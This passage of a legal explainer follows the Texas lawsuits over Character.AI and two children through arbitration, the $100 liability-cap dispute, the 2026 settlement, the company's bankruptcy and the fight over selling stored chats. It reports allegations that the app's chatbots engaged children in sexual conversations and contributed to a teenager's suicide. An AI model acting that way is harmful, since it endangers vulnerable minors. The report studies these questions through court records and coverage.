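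Contract law usually lets a person under 18 cancel a contract, which helps B.R. at least as much as J.F. She was 9 when she began using the app, and her mother didn't know about it, so she could hardly have accepted the terms for her daughter. The company might have argued that B.R. lied about her age, which weakens a child's right to cancel in some states.

### Which child returned to court

One of the two families told the court it had won a partial arbitration award and asked the court to lift the stay, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (1 October 2025). Three weeks later, Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge had lifted the stay on one child's strict liability and negligence claims. The child's side had reported that an arbitrator found these claims fell outside the arbitration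 clause.

Neither report names the child, and the public accounts of the docket don't show which one it was. J.F. seems more likely, because his mother said in September that her family had filed for arbitration to have the contract declared void and that the company had recently questioned her son under oath. A partial award a few weeks later would fit that account. But A.R. may have brought her own arbitration, and nobody has published anything about its progress.

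If the child was J.F., B.R.'s claims probably stayed on hold until the settlement. If the child was B.R., her claims were back in court for less than three months before the parties announced a settlement. In that case, the arbitrator would have decided only whether her claims belonged in court or arbitration, without confirming anything about her chats.

### The Senate testimony and the $100 cap

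J.F.'s mother, A.F., testified as "Jane Doe" before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. In her written statement, *Testimony of A.F.* (A.F., 2025), she said the company had "forced us into an arbitration" under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100, and that the company refused to take part in arbitration once her family filed for it.

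She also said that the company had compelled her son to give a deposition (questioning under oath before a trial) while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team. She was speaking about her own family, not about B.R.

At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the company had tried to force her into arbitration "and then offered you a hundred bucks". She answered, "That is correct", according to *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*, an Ars Technica report. Her written statement instead describes a cap, which limits what the company would owe if it lost and is not an offer to pay.

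Character.AI told Ars Technica that it had never offered her $100 or argued that its liability in her case was limited to that amount. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the terms could contain such a cap even if the company's lawyers had never used it against her.

### The settlement

On 6 January 2026, the parties told the Texas court that they had reached a settlement and asked it to pause the case again. Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026) reported that they expected the deal to lead to a "global resolution" of similar cases. The settlement covered five lawsuits in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. It also included the founders and Google.

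The court filings described a "settlement in principle" and contained no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported. They didn't disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements, according to the Associated Press (2026). Courts usually review a child's settlement because children can't give up legal claims on their own. The judge considers whether the deal is fair to the child, and can approve it without deciding whether the allegations are true.

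It is unclear whether the Texas settlement was ever completed. In Florida, the court dismissed Garcia's case in January and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows that a law firm was still claiming a share of the pending settlement in February. Jones dates the final dismissal to October 2026.

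The Colorado families had signed their settlement agreements by the end of July but were still waiting for judges to approve them, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). No comparable report has appeared for Texas. In June 2026, Law360's list of its coverage of the Texas case ended with the January announcement, and the case page of Tech Justice Law, which represented the families, listed no outcome.

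The settlement is weak evidence for or against B.R.'s claim. Companies settle when they expect to lose, but also to avoid legal costs, bad publicity and the risk of a damaging precedent. This deal covered five lawsuits, including two over suicides, so the defendants could have had good reason to sign it whatever they thought of B.R.'s claim.

About a week after the announcement, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement saying that the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens". The same law firm had dismissed the company's safety features in the Texas complaint. Character.AI had since banned under-18s from its chats, which may have changed the lawyers' minds. But the two sides negotiated the statement and issued it just after a settlement, so it isn't an independent judgement of the app.

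### The bankruptcy and the stored chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its business. The company estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL. Disney made the opening bid of $20 million for some of the assets.

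Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that Disney would pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The app, brand and models would go to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for more than $32 million. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, called this buyer a mystery company, but Harrison Dupré had already reported that a judge made Character.AI name the buyer's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

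If the company still owed the Texas families settlement money in October, they would have to claim it in the bankruptcy alongside the company's other creditors. They probably couldn't pursue the new owner, because the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Google and the founders also joined the settlement and are not in bankruptcy, so how much the families stood to lose depends on who had promised to pay them, which is secret.

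The sale also affects what anyone could still learn about B.R. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), so her conversations may still exist. The company says it won't transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to the buyer. Its announcement doesn't explain how it will recognise children who registered as adults, as B.R. may have done, but her lawsuit gave the company a reason to find her account.

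Accounts left out of the sale won't necessarily be deleted, and the announcement doesn't mention what will happen to their data. Deletion would protect B.R.'s privacy, but it could also destroy the best evidence of what the app wrote to her.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, state attorneys general told the judge he should address the protection of minors and users' privacy before any sale of data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. On 20 November, they asked him to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from any sale, Jones reported. They cited Federal Trade Commission cases, including one in 2022 in which WW International and its children's app Kurbo had to destroy models built with data from children under 13.

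That remedy resembles the one the Texas families requested. Applying it to B.R. would require evidence that the company had trained a model on her chats. Such evidence may exist. The states' filings indicate that the company told its proposed buyer it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. By late November, the bankruptcy case had a consumer privacy ombudsman, who advises the court on how a sale would affect customers' data.

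### What the Florida judge decided

The Texas court's reported rulings concerned where the claims should be heard and whether to pause them. The closest thing to a ruling on the substance came in the Florida case over the 14-year-old boy's suicide, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the mother's product liability, wrongful death and other claims on free-speech grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

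When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would give the plaintiff a valid claim. Conway heard no witnesses and didn't decide what the chatbot had written or whether it had contributed to the boy's death. Her ruling let Garcia try to prove those things, but the case settled before trial.

She declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, which left her free to decide otherwise later. FIRE reported that the company asked for permission to appeal immediately. Her ruling would not have bound the Texas court, but the families' lawyers could have cited it as a reason to let their claims continue.

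### The questions left open about B.R.

The first unanswered question is what the app wrote to B.R., whose complaint quoted none of her chats. Discovery was the obvious way to get them, and the Florida case shows that it can work. Garcia (2025), the boy's mother, told the Senate that she learned only through her lawsuit of messages he sent in the minutes before his death. She said her lawyers had reviewed them but she hadn't been allowed to see them herself. B.R.'s chats might likewise have reached the lawyers without becoming public.

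Even a complete set of chats wouldn't have settled whether the app harmed B.R. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, lists causation among the questions the settlements leave open, because many things influence a person's behaviour. He writes that when OpenAI was sued over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, the company disputed the cause of the boy's death, pointed to his earlier problems and said its chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. Character.AI could have made a similar argument about B.R., using her history and whatever warnings the app had shown her.

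No court decided whether the app's design was defective either. Lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product, to which strict liability can apply, or a service that delivers speech. Calvert thinks the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and he argues that this protection would probably defeat most injury claims, including those based on negligence. On that view, A.R. could have lost even if she had proved everything she alleged about the chats.

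### Later lawsuits

Other families kept suing. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three new complaints in the week of the Senate hearing. In December 2025, a mother sued in Virginia over her son's case, which is the closest to B.R.'s because both children were 11 when their mothers sued and both suits alleged sexual chats.

The Virginia mother's case could be easier to prove because she found her son's messages. If authentic, they would be direct evidence that the app had engaged an 11-year-old sexually. They would also make A.R.'s account more plausible, since her daughter used the same company's app at a similar age. But they couldn't show which Characters B.R. talked to, what those Characters wrote or how she reacted.

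The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how common the problem was, because families whose children had no trouble with the app don't sue. The later complaints also aren't fully independent of the earlier ones. The Texas and Florida cases had drawn heavy press coverage, and the Social Media Victims Law Center represented the families in all five cases that settled together in January 2026.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. According to Jones, the state's attorney general alleged that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for users under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed that use. A.R.'s lawyers had made similar allegations about B.R.'s data, but a state attorney general, unlike a private family, can enforce the federal children's privacy law.

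A state can also usually continue an enforcement case against a company in bankruptcy, although the state may have trouble collecting any money it wins. Kentucky could therefore still obtain findings about how the company treated young children's data. Those findings would probably concern the company's general practices, and B.R.'s own chats would matter only if someone introduced them as evidence.
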